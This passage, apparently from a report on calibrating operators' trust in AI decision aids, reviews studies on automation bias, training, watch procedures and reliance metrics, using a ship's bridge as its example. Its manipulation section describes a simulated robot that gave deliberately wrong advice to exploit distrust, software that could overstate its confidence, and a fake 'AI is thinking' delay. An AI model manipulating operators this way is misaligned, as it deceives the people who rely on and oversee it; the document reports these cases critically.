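Corrections narrowed the gap in all 6 cases of over-trust, while extra explanations narrowed it in only 1 of 4. However, the scoring rules produced much of this difference. A correction counted as evidence that the machine was trustworthy, so it raised the machine's score, *M*, and narrowed the gap unless the person's trust rose even more. In 3 of the 6 cases, the person's trust also rose, but by less than *M*. An explanation that only added background did not change *M*. The experimenters also chose when to step in, often just after a participant's trust had fallen, so the study can't show what caused the changes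 that followed.

Correction also requires someone to know that the output is wrong. The experimenters knew because they had planted the flaw. If the officer's system had identified contact 12 as a patch of rain, it would not have recommended turning away from it. When heavy rain has made the system less reliable and nobody can tell which outputs are wrong, the remedy is for the officer to check more of them.

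The participants in this study were graduates, professionals and doctoral students who used a chatbot on artificial data, not operators in a control room, and a wrong answer could not hurt anyone. For someone designing a ship's bridge or a control room, the study is useful mainly for the faults it exposed in the method.

### How the gap can mislead

The machine estimate started at 0.925 because the language model behind the chatbot had scored 92.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The human estimates started between 0.540 and 0.746, so all 15 sessions began in under-trust before anyone had asked the chatbot a question. A general test is weak evidence of whether a model can analyse a legal dispute. Ding and colleagues conclude that the machine estimate should start from evidence about the specific task, or that the software should report no gap until it has enough evidence.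 On a ship, this would mean starting from trials in similar waters and weather.

The thresholds did not work as intended either. The legal tasks had the strictest threshold but triggered a response on the smallest share of steps, 64% compared with 82% for the financial tasks, because the gaps in the legal sessions were smaller. Across all three tasks, the share was about 72%, and an operator learns almost nothing from an alarm that sounds that often. A threshold of about 0.15 would have triggered a response on half of the steps, but no one has shown that a gap of 0.15 means the same thing in different tasks.

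A more basic problem is that a gap shows only that the two estimates differ, not which one is wrong, and both can be wrong together. Suppose the officer's estimated trust is 0.80 and the system's estimated trustworthiness is 0.78, but in tonight's rain only 55% of its recommendations are sound. With a gap of only 0.02, the software reports that her trust is well calibrated. On the *Royal Majesty*, the officers trusted the GPS, and an estimate of its trustworthiness based on its record would also have been high, so the gap would have been close to zero as the ship drifted towards Nantucket.

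Ding and colleagues suggest deciding whether to intervene based on the underlying evidence instead of the difference between two numbers. An officer can work out what to do next from a message such as "You accepted the last three turns without opening the radar picture, and the camera could not confirm those contacts", but not from "Trust gap: 0.22".

### Prompts triggered by behaviour

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) compared people's choices with those that would have worked best, instead of estimating trust as a number. Their software inferred over-trust if a person left a task to the machine but would have been more likely to get it right themselves.

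People recruited online flew a simulated drone along a road to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could either let the drone inspect the road or check the picture themselves. For the first six checkpoints, the drone was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm began and its accuracy fell to 50%, while people who checked the pictures themselves were right about 86% of the time. An on-screen indicator showed the drone's reliability throughout.

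In four groups, the software gave a cue when a participant chose automatic inspection during the storm and had also chosen it at one or more of the previous two checkpoints. Each of these groups received a different kind of cue, and a fifth group received none. Of the 194 participants, 116 got far enough along the route for the analysis.

| Cue | Inspected by hand in good weather | Inspected by hand in the storm | Correct in the storm |
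|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a cue, people did not change their behaviour significantly, even though they could hear the thunder and see the indicator drop. All four cues led people to inspect more by hand. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", worked best, perhaps because it referred to the decision the person had just made.

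The effect on performance is less certain. The differences in accuracy between the groups could have arisen by chance, although the group that saw the message was significantly better than the group without cues at telling potholes from clear road. The figures are at least consistent with each other. If people do 63% of inspections by hand and get 86% of those right, and the drone gets half of the rest right, overall accuracy should be about 73%, close to the 72% measured.

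The failure of the standing indicator seems to conflict with McGuirl and Sarter's finding that pilots did better when they could see a system's changing confidence. The pilots were trained professionals with time to learn the display, whereas the drone participants had only a few minutes. A ship's officer is more like the pilots, but she may also stop noticing a display she has seen for months.

The drone experiment had two advantages that a ship lacks. Okamura and Yamada set the drone's reliability themselves, so the cue was never based on a mistaken estimate. A ship's software would have to use its trust parameter, and if that were too low, the cue could lead the officer to reject good advice. The storm also did not make people worse at the task. At sea, rain may reduce the AI's accuracy from 95% to 70% and the officer's from 90% to 60%. By the experiment's rule, she would be right to follow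 the AI, and no cue would appear. But three in ten recommendations would be wrong, and she should probably slow the ship down.

### Changing how much the system shows

A system can show an operator more evidence, rather than a warning, when she seems too ready to accept its advice. Akash, McMahon and colleagues tested this in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) with a simulated robot that searched buildings for gunmen and advised a person whether to wear light or heavy armour. The advice was right 70% of the time. Searching took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting a gunman in light armour added 20 seconds.

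The robot could show its advice alone, its advice with a bar indicating the level of danger it had measured, or both of these with seven thermal images from inside the building. The researchers used data from 196 people to build a model that estimates trust from whether a person agrees with the advice, and workload from how long they take to answer. Software then used the model to choose how much detail to show for each building. Two further experiments, with 100 and 97 people, compared this adaptive display with fixed ones.

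People made the best decisions when they always saw the images, but they also took longest. The adaptive display fell between the displays with the least and the most detail on both measures. The designers could move it along this range by changing the weight ζ in the score that the software tried to maximise:

score = ζ × (quality of decisions) + (1 − ζ) × (speed of response)

The software never showed the images with ζ at 0.5, but with ζ at 0.95 it often showed them when it estimated that trust was high. Adapting the display this way is useful where seconds matter, but these results give no reason to think it produces better decisions than simply showing people the evidence. If an officer has time to check everything, the company has little reason to hide any of it.

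The model also represented trust crudely. People in a state of high trust were modeled as agreeing about 98% of the time, and people in a state of low trust as almost never agreeing. The starting probability of high trust was 87%. With those figures, a single disagreement would cut it to about 13%. An officer who sensibly rejected one bad recommendation would be classed as distrustful, so the display would change.

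Trained professionals seem to make more mistakes when their trust is very high or very low. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, gave doctors a simulated AI's diagnoses and asked them to rate their trust in it after each case. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

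The software then added reasons why a diagnosis might be wrong, but only when a doctor's trust was above 8 out of 10. At those times, over-reliance fell by 10 to 23% across the doctors and two groups of lay people answering science questions. Reasons in favour of the advice, shown only when trust was below 5, made people less likely to reject correct answers. Showing either kind of reason every time helped less, and sometimes did harm. On the science questions, forcing a 10-second pause when trust was high also reduced over-reliance.

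These results depended on people reporting their trust after every case, just after learning the right answer. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried five methods of inferring trust from the record of earlier answers. None scored above 0.5 at detecting either high or low trust on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false flags, where 1 is perfect. For example, a method that misses half of the moments when trust is high, and whose flags are false half the time, scores 0.5.

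### Trust after an error and its correction

When an operator sees an error that the system then corrects, her trust should change in two ways. Suppose the AI labels contact 12 a motor vessel, then changes the label to fishing vessel a minute later, when the camera picks up its lights. The officer has good reason to believe the new label. She also has a new reason to doubt the next label the AI gives to a faint echo in the rain. Software that only raises its machine estimate after a correction, as CRiDiT did, does not account for this new reason for doubt.

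In the CRiDiT sessions, trust rose after 5 of the 9 corrections and fell after 3. Ding and colleagues suggest that a correction can lower trust by revealing a flaw that the person had missed. If so, the lower trust may be better calibrated, and a designer would be wrong to try to restore it.

An error can also reduce trust in whoever made it without increasing trust in whoever caught it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a course timetable with a simulated human adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course. The adviser later found the error, alone or by consulting an AI, or an AI monitoring the conversation flagged it. All participants ended up with a valid timetable.

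People who saw an error trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the same adviser again. They did not trust the AI more for helping to correct the error. The fall in trust looked smallest when the AI monitored the conversation automatically, but the differences between versions were not statistically significant.

The experiment concerned a person's errors, so it can't show how trust in an AI recovers after the AI makes errors. Kim and colleagues cite Han and Ko, who found in 2025 that obvious errors in AI-assisted advice can sharply reduce trust, and that later corrections may partly restore it. They also cite Dzindolet and colleagues, who found in 2003 that information about a system's limits and errors helped people avoid relying on it too much or too little. On the bridge, the display could keep a short note such as "Contact 12: now fishing vessel, was motor vessel; camera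 identified lights". The officer could then judge whether the cause of the error still applies to contact 14.

### Manipulation and distraction

A system that estimates its operator's trust could use the estimate to steer her. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, showed in a simulation how this could happen unintentionally. The simulated robot advises a person whether to put on protective gear before entering a building. Its software uses a model of how the person will respond to plan the advice that gets the best results for the mission.

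In one version of the model, a person who doesn't follow the robot's advice does the opposite. If the chance of following it is 20%, correct advice leads to the right action 20% of the time, and deliberately wrong advice does so 80% of the time. The planning software therefore recommended the wrong action. Lowering the person's trust further could even improve its results, because that made the opposite response more likely. When the model instead assumed that distrustful people ignore the robot and use their own judgement, false advice no longer had this advantage.

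No human took part, and few officers would do the exact opposite of what a system recommends, but the same logic applies to less extreme cases. Software that scores itself on whether the officer makes the right turn could learn to overstate its confidence when she seems doubtful, because this gets better results on average. She would then not know the software's actual confidence when it was wrong.

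Guo and colleagues propose adding a reward whenever the robot's action increases trust, with the reward shrinking as the mission goes on. In their simulation the robot could gain trust only by giving correct advice, so the reward encouraged honesty. A real system might also gain trust through a confident tone or a polished display, and the reward would then encourage over-trust.

CRiDiT is a milder but more realistic example. Its rules showed a person in under-trust a message saying that the system performed well in general and that they could rely on it to improve efficiency. The benchmark score put every session in under-trust at the start, so the rules called for this reassurance before the chatbot had shown that it performed well. Nobody meant to deceive the participants, but the message encouraged them to rely on the chatbot on the basis of a faulty estimate.

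Srinivasan and Thomason propose telling users that the system models their trust, and they reject any use of the trust model that misrepresents the AI's beliefs. In one of their experiments, when trust was low, the screen displayed "AI is thinking" for 10 seconds although the AI was doing no extra work. This small deception did not improve people's decisions, which supports their rule against misrepresentation.

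Under a stricter rule, a ship's system could use its estimate of the officer's trust to decide when to show a reminder, but never to change the recommendation, the confidence figure or the evidence she can open. Reminders should prompt her to check more, not to rely more, because false reassurance is the more harmful mistake. If she seems to trust the system too little, it can show her that the radar and camera agree on contact 12 and let her draw the conclusion.

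Another objection is that reminders can distract the operator. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that constantly monitoring information about a system's reliability can increase workload, which is a reason to show it selectively. It describes the Predictive Reliance Calibrator, which decides whether to show confidence information by predicting how it would change the person's reliance. Each reminder also takes time. If the officer has only 20 seconds to spare after checking a recommendation, a forced pause of 10 seconds fits, particularly if she can spend it checking. A 10-second pause followed by 15 seconds of reading would take too long, so the software should then show only the bearing on which to look.

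## Training operators and writing procedures for supervision

A reminder to check a recommendation helps only if the officer knows how to check it, has time to do so, and is allowed to act on what she finds. These conditions depend on how her company trains its officers, what its procedures require them to do on watch, and how many people it puts on the bridge.

### How supervision fails

Automation bias is one of several ways supervision fails. Operators also become complacent, checking a system too little because it has been reliable. They stop responding to alarms after too many false ones (alarm fatigue). They lose skills they no longer use, and sometimes they reject a whole system after one bad error. A shipping company could look for signs of each of these failures.

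| Problem | In the logs | On the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | She accepts turns that the raw radar picture contradicts | She can repeat the advice but not the evidence for it |
| Complacency | She opens the radar picture less often each month | She does paperwork while the system steers |
| Alarm fatigue | She silences alarms before opening the contact's details | Someone has taped over the buzzer |
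| Loss of skill | Months pass between turns made by hand | She calls the master for routine manoeuvres |
| Rejection | Use drops after one error and stays low in clear weather | Officers warn each other not to use the system |

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. An officer who accepts a turn within two seconds may have been watching the contact for ten minutes. Making few checks is also reasonable on an empty sea, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that definitions of complacency usually compare the number of checks an operator makes with the number the task requires. Because logs don't record glances out of the window, someone also has to observe the officers on watch. In a doctoral thesis on autonomous ships, Lynch developed a list of behaviours for assessing the teams that operate them.

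People are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is ending, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. When writing supervision procedures, a company could therefore start with the last hour of the night watch. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites studies in which people could not sustain efficient attention for hours, so telling a tired officer to concentrate probably won't help much.

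Using a system less after it makes errors can be sensible, but it is a mistake for an officer to switch the system off on clear nights because it failed in the rain. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), an experiment with 577 people, those who had seen an AI make more errors were willing to pay less to use it. *Understanding Is Key* reports that overloaded operators are more likely to abandon automation if its error causes them more problems.

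Operators may also reject a system that has made no dramatic error. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes a field study in which radiologists in two of three hospital departments disengaged from AI advice because weighing it took too much effort. The logs would look much the same if the radiologists had distrusted the AI, but showing them how accurate it was would not have reduced the effort.

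### Experiments with professionals

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists graded each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images, which established the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

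| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers scored 37 percentage points lower when the AI's advice was wrong than when it was right. Part of that gap may come from correct advice raising the scores in the middle column. *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out that the AI was simulated, so the figures are a poor forecast for any real product.

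Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without an AI. On scans where the AI wrongly flagged an aneurysm, the inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers gave 19 such ratings both times. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice reduced accuracy in a professional dermatology task from 51% to 44%. The participants adopted correct advice in only about 10% of the cases they had first got wrong, so a general tendency to ignore advice seems to have partly protected them from the misleading advice.

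Classroom training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

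Doctors who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9%, and those who received a mix of sound and flawed ones scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on cases with sound recommendations, the second group scored about 62% on cases with flawed ones. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial could not test whether it helped.

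Operators can also interpret a situation correctly and still follow the wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists with erroneous AI estimates of breast-cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, the trainees still changed their recommendation for the patient to match the AI's estimate. A ship's officer might recognise a fishing boat and then accept a turn that makes sense only if the radar echo is rain. A trainer should ask her both what the contact is and which turn it calls for.

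### Training with real failures

Officers need to learn the system's operating conditions, experience its failures in a simulator, practise taking over from it and maintain the skills to work without it. Of these, experiencing failures has the clearest experimental support.

An officer who has learned how operating conditions affect the system can trust it less as soon as the rain starts. A general warning that the system may fail has much less effect than experiencing a failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all the students to cross-check the aid, and half of them also encountered two faults during practice that it had missed.

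When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 80% of the students who had only received the warning overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses during practice. At the second miss, by which time the first group had also experienced one, the figures were 22% and 18%.

The practice did not help when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. About 74% of students followed the wrong diagnosis, with no real difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. Trainees therefore need to experience each kind of failure. Bridge training would include at least one boat that the system misses and one patch of rain that it recommends turning away from.

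Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested 88 students on a similar task. Of those who had already met one wrong diagnosis, 4.5% followed a wrong one at the end of the session, compared with 20.4% of the others. The first group also looked at more of the readings needed to check each diagnosis (97% against 92%), without taking significantly longer. The benefit is large, but the two failures came at most about two hours apart. A ship's officer might meet her next failure a year after the course, so the company should repeat the exercise.

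Eleven students followed the final wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened every reading that contradicted it. Four of these five seem not to have taken in what they saw, which Reichenbach and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". This lapse would look like a proper check in a log that recorded only which displays an officer opened. Trainers can catch it by asking the officer to say what the radar shows before she accepts the advice.

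These were small laboratory studies of students, and training reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that practice alone does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, even among experts. The results are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", since 18% of the students with practice still overlooked the first fault that the automation missed.

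Too many failures in training can make operators trust a system too little. Students who saw the aid fail early still trusted it less than other students did, even after it had given more than ten correct diagnoses. If the ship's system is wrong once in 50 recommendations but fails in every third exercise, officers may learn to reject it. Trainers should include plenty of correct recommendations and tell officers how often the real system is wrong in each kind of water.

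An officer should practise taking over in rain, at night and halfway through a turn. In Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch's *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), people who had worked with the most automated of three aids had trouble returning to manual work. This happened within an experiment, so it is weak evidence about skills lost over years.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that operators gradually lose skills they don't use. But they usually take over from a machine because something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than they would for routine work and have had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

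The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* notes that airlines have learned to teach pilots how each automatic mode works and can fail, and to let them sometimes fly by hand, but it gives no figures for how much this helps. An equivalent at sea might be for the officer to handle the ship herself in three encounters with other ships a week, in clear weather, with the AI's recommendations hidden and its alarms on. At ten minutes each, these would take half an hour a week.

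### Procedures on watch

The effects of training fade, so the company also needs routines that make checking a normal part of the watch. The time estimates for the four routines below are invented.

| Procedure | What the officer does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Own reading first | Records what a contact is and who gives way before seeing the AI's answer | 15 seconds per contact |
| Independent check | Compares the contact with the radar and the view from the window, then decides | 60 seconds per recommendation |
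| Calling out changes | Says "System at level 2, I have the steering", and the lookout repeats it | 5 seconds per change |
| Handover | Tells the next officer which faults and unusual settings the system has | 3 minutes per watch |

Requiring the officer to record her own reading before she sees the advice is a form of cognitive forcing. With 80 seconds to act, she could spend 15 on her own reading and 60 on the check, but the system would have to detect other vessels at 0.97 nautical miles instead of 0.89. Recording the reading early is better, because a contact three nautical miles away and closing at 20 knots leaves her nine minutes.

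The evidence for cognitive forcing is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which it reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did in tasks with one decision at a time. But three versions failed to reduce the bias when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants who don't enjoy thinking hard. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes earlier findings that people often consider the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. An officer who has to fill in a form for every buoy will soon enter the same answer each time.

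In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors 16 dermatology questions each. The doctors recorded their own answers before seeing an AI's answer and the medical sources it cited. They then judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

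| Situation | A source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it cannot show how many errors the procedure prevented. It does show that recording an answer is not enough to make people stand by it. The doctors were most easily misled when they thought the AI's sources supported its wrong answer. Those wrong answers may also have been more plausible in other ways, so the sources may not account for the whole difference.

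One reason for the Royal Navy's habit of looking out of the window is that the view from the bridge does not depend on which evidence the AI selects, whereas a radar echo highlighted by the AI may repeat its error. At night or in fog, the officer needs another independent source, such as a second radar on a different frequency. If none is available, she should slow down.

The officer calls out each change of authority so that she and the lookout agree on who is steering. If she is alone, she can still say it aloud as a reminder to look at the steering display.

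A handover should cover what the next officer can't see at a glance. For example, the outgoing officer might say, "The camera lost two contacts in the rain at 1:20, the system twice mistook a rain patch for a vessel, and the master has not allowed it to steer again." Without this, the next officer would start the watch trusting the system as much as he did yesterday. He should repeat the faults back and check the settings himself, including the depth alarm.

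### The substituted coxswain

Handovers also have to cover changes in people. In 2018, a boat recovery went wrong when an inexperienced coxswain took over in Akrotiri Bay, Cyprus, where the destroyer HMS *Diamond* had little room to manoeuvre. Ben Keith of Frazer-Nash Consultancy, a former captain of the ship, uses it as an example of trust that no longer matches what a team can do.

Frazer-Nash Consultancy's slides show the team as a diagram of connected parts: the captain, the second-in-command, the navigator, a trainee officer of the watch, the boat and the wind. The next diagram changes only the label "Boat" to "Trainee Boat", so the team now has two trainees instead of one. The slides include no analysis of how much this affected the team, but a team that can support one beginner may be unable to support two.

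The same could happen with the collision-avoidance system if a relief officer who has never seen it fail joins the ship. The ship would lose much of its protection against wrong advice, even with the same software and weather. The master could assign an experienced second officer, keep more distance from other ships, or postpone the passage through the strait.

### Workload and the right to say no

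A procedure that requires officers to check every recommendation works only if they have time to do so, however well trained they are. If each check takes 60 seconds and the system makes 20 recommendations an hour, checking takes a third of the watch. At 48 recommendations an hour, checking leaves only 12 minutes of each hour for navigation, the radio and all other duties. The company then has to add a second officer, slow the ship or reduce the number of recommendations.

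Bainbridge also found it ironic that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to monitor the machine and do whatever the designers could not automate.

When such an arrangement fails, the operator may take the blame. The Straits Times quotes a 2019 paper by Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the person nearest the controls of a complex automated system can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, even though they had little control over what happened.

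In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggests reducing automation bias by making users feel accountable for their decisions. This may encourage an officer to check the system's advice if she has the time and means to do so, but if she has neither, it only determines in advance who will be blamed.

People sometimes accept recommendations they doubt. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, found that participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Ship software can make this worse if accepting a turn takes one key press but rejecting it requires a written reason, because a busy officer will tend to accept. Both choices should take the same effort, and any request for reasons can wait until the end of the watch.

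Officers' right to refuse a recommendation also depends on how the master responds when they use it. If the master criticises an officer for a needless refusal that made the ship ten minutes late, other officers will learn to accept recommendations. Boardman and McNeish include ways to report mistakes and loss of human control among the safeguards an organisation needs. The company can look up when an officer last refused a recommendation and how the master responded. If reviewers find wrong advice in the records but nobody has refused any for a year, officers probably don't feel able to refuse.

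### Redesign instead of vigilance

Critics of training argue that if experts and warned operators still follow wrong advice, the remedy is to change the system rather than demand more vigilance. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, treats automation bias as a problem of technical design and organisation as well as of users.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* supports this argument. In this trial, 72 AI-trained doctors could consult ChatGPT on six cases, and the researchers planted errors in its answers to three of them. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a score with a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with plausible values from 1.4 to 13.9. The other models had a good chance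 of spotting the errors because the researchers had planted them, but their ratings would be less useful against an error that all four models made.

Redesigning an AI can also replace one kind of error with another. For example, an AI can withhold its answer when its confidence is low, leaving the operator to decide without it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the overall harm from automation bias but led to more missed cases. A collision-avoidance system that can't identify an echo should therefore mark it as unidentified instead of showing nothing, and officers should train with such echoes in a simulator before they encounter them at sea.

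## Testing whether operators rely on the system appropriately

Displays, reminders and training are meant to help officers follow good advice and reject bad advice. To find out whether its officers do this, a shipping company has to watch them use the system when some of the advice is wrong. In many studies, researchers instead ask people how much they trust a system, which is cheaper, but the answers are a poor guide to what people do.

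### Why questionnaires are not enough

Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies of AI advice in risky or uncertain decisions. They conclude that people do not consistently rely on a system less when they report trusting it less. The evidence is thin, because most of the six studies measured attitudes or intention to use a system. Only Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, deliberately introduced AI errors. In their experiment, trust ratings fell modestly after the errors, and reliance fell even less.

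Suppose the officer rates her trust in the system at 8 out of 10, then lowers her rating to 5 after it misses a boat. The number of recommendations she accepts without checking falls only from 18 in 20 to 17 in 20. From a questionnaire alone, we might think she had learned from the error, but the ship is hardly any safer because she still accepts most recommendations unchecked.

Trust scales respond to real differences between systems. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes tests of a 12-item scale and a three-item version, in which scores changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy. The short version also predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. But the link between trust and behaviour can be weak. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with a conversational AI, trust in the AI's competence was the only dimension of trust that predicted reliance.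 People who scored one standard deviation higher on that dimension relied on the AI about a fifth of a standard deviation more.

A questionnaire can still help explain a bad result. If an officer follows wrong advice and reports high trust, she may need to experience more of the system's failures in training. If she follows it and reports low trust, she may be short of time or afraid to refuse, and that training would not help.

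### Counting right and wrong advice separately

Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that an operator follows, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that she rejects. Testers need both measures because an operator can score zero on over-reliance by rejecting all advice, or zero on under-reliance by accepting all of it.

In this invented trial, two officers each receive 200 recommendations, of which 160 are right.

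| | Officer C | Officer D |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 128 of 160 | 152 of 160 |
| Wrong advice followed | 32 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Over-reliance | 80% | 50% |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 5% |
| Share of all advice followed | 80% | 86% |
| Right decisions | 136 | 172 |

Officer C follows right and wrong advice equally often. She makes 136 right decisions, while an officer who accepted everything would make 160. Yet a tester who compared only how much of the advice she follows (80%) with how much of it is right (80%) would call her reliance perfect. Officer D makes 172 right decisions because she catches half of the system's errors, but the same comparison would make her seem to follow it slightly too often.

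The last row assumes that rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision, and rejecting right advice always leads to a wrong one. In practice, an officer may sense that a turn is wrong without finding a better one. With *a* for the share of advice that is right, *u* for under-reliance, *o* for over-reliance, and *q* for the chance that rejecting wrong advice leads to a right decision,

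share of right decisions = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)*q*

Officer D loses 8 right decisions by rejecting good advice and gains 20*q* by rejecting bad advice, so she does better than the AI alone only if *q* is above 0.4. A trial should record both that officers rejected a recommendation and what they did next.

Counting decisions also treats every error as equally bad. Suppose that following a wrong recommendation is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, as in the earlier example for open water. Officer C's weighted error total is then 32 × 9 + 32 = 320, and Officer D's is 20 × 9 + 8 = 188. An officer who rejected all 200 recommendations would do better than either, with a total of 160, provided that rejection was otherwise safe. With this weighting, advice that is right only 80% of the time is worth following only if the officer can catch more of the errors than Officer D does.

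An officer who acts as the system recommends may have reached the same conclusion on her own. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes two measures that compare a person's first answer with her final one. One is how often she switched to the AI's answer when she was wrong at first and the AI was right. The other is how often she kept her own answer when she was right at first and the AI was wrong. In the dermatology study of 46 doctors who recorded their own answers first, the doctors switched in 110 of 171 such cases (64%) and kept their own answers in 31 of 48 (65%).

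These measures require asking for a first answer, which can itself make people more careful. That does not matter if officers also record their own reading on watch. If they don't, testers can ask for a first answer in only some encounters and compare the results with the rest.

Advice from language models is harder to score, because an answer can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) notes. Testers can split the answer into separate claims. If the model correctly identifies a fishing boat but gets its course wrong, they can record whether the officer accepted each claim. Researchers have not yet agreed on a standard set of measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews the measures in use and argues that researchers should agree on a standard set. A company comparing two suppliers'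 trials should ask for the underlying counts so it can calculate the same measures for both.

### Relying too much, or in the wrong places

Officer C's results seem contradictory. She does worse than the AI alone, which suggests she should follow it more, but half her errors come from following it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, trace such contradictions to a definition of appropriate reliance that mixes two problems. A person may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or follow it in the wrong cases.

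Their method uses cases in which the person's own answer differs from the AI's. The reliance level is the share of these cases in which she chooses the AI's answer. The invented example below has 100 disagreements in which either the officer or the AI is right.

| | Clear weather | Rain, among fishing boats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| AI right | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Officer right | 5 | 35 | 40 |
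| Times she follows the AI | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Her right final decisions | 37 | 27 | 64 |

The calculation needs four figures:

1. The baseline is the result of the better fixed policy. Always following the AI gives 60 right decisions and never following it gives 40, so the baseline is 60.
2. The benchmark is the best result anyone could expect with the same information. Following the AI in clear weather and her own judgement in the rain gives 45 + 35, or 80.
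3. The officer's actual result is 64.
4. The last figure is the best result at her own reliance level. If she follows the AI 60 times, the best choice is all 50 cases in clear weather and 10 in the rain, which gives about 76.

The difference between the benchmark and the baseline, 20 right decisions, is the most she could gain by combining her judgement with the AI's. Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of it:

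reliance loss = (80 − 76) / 20 = 0.2

discrimination loss = (76 − 64) / 20 = 0.6

Three-quarters of the officer's loss therefore comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Telling her to trust it less would address only the other quarter. She needs to learn that it is better than she is in clear weather and worse among fishing boats in the rain. If she followed it in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she would have no reliance loss but would be right only 50 times.

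The benchmark allows for errors that nobody could have foreseen from the information available, whereas Henrique and Santos's measure counts them as miscalibrated trust.

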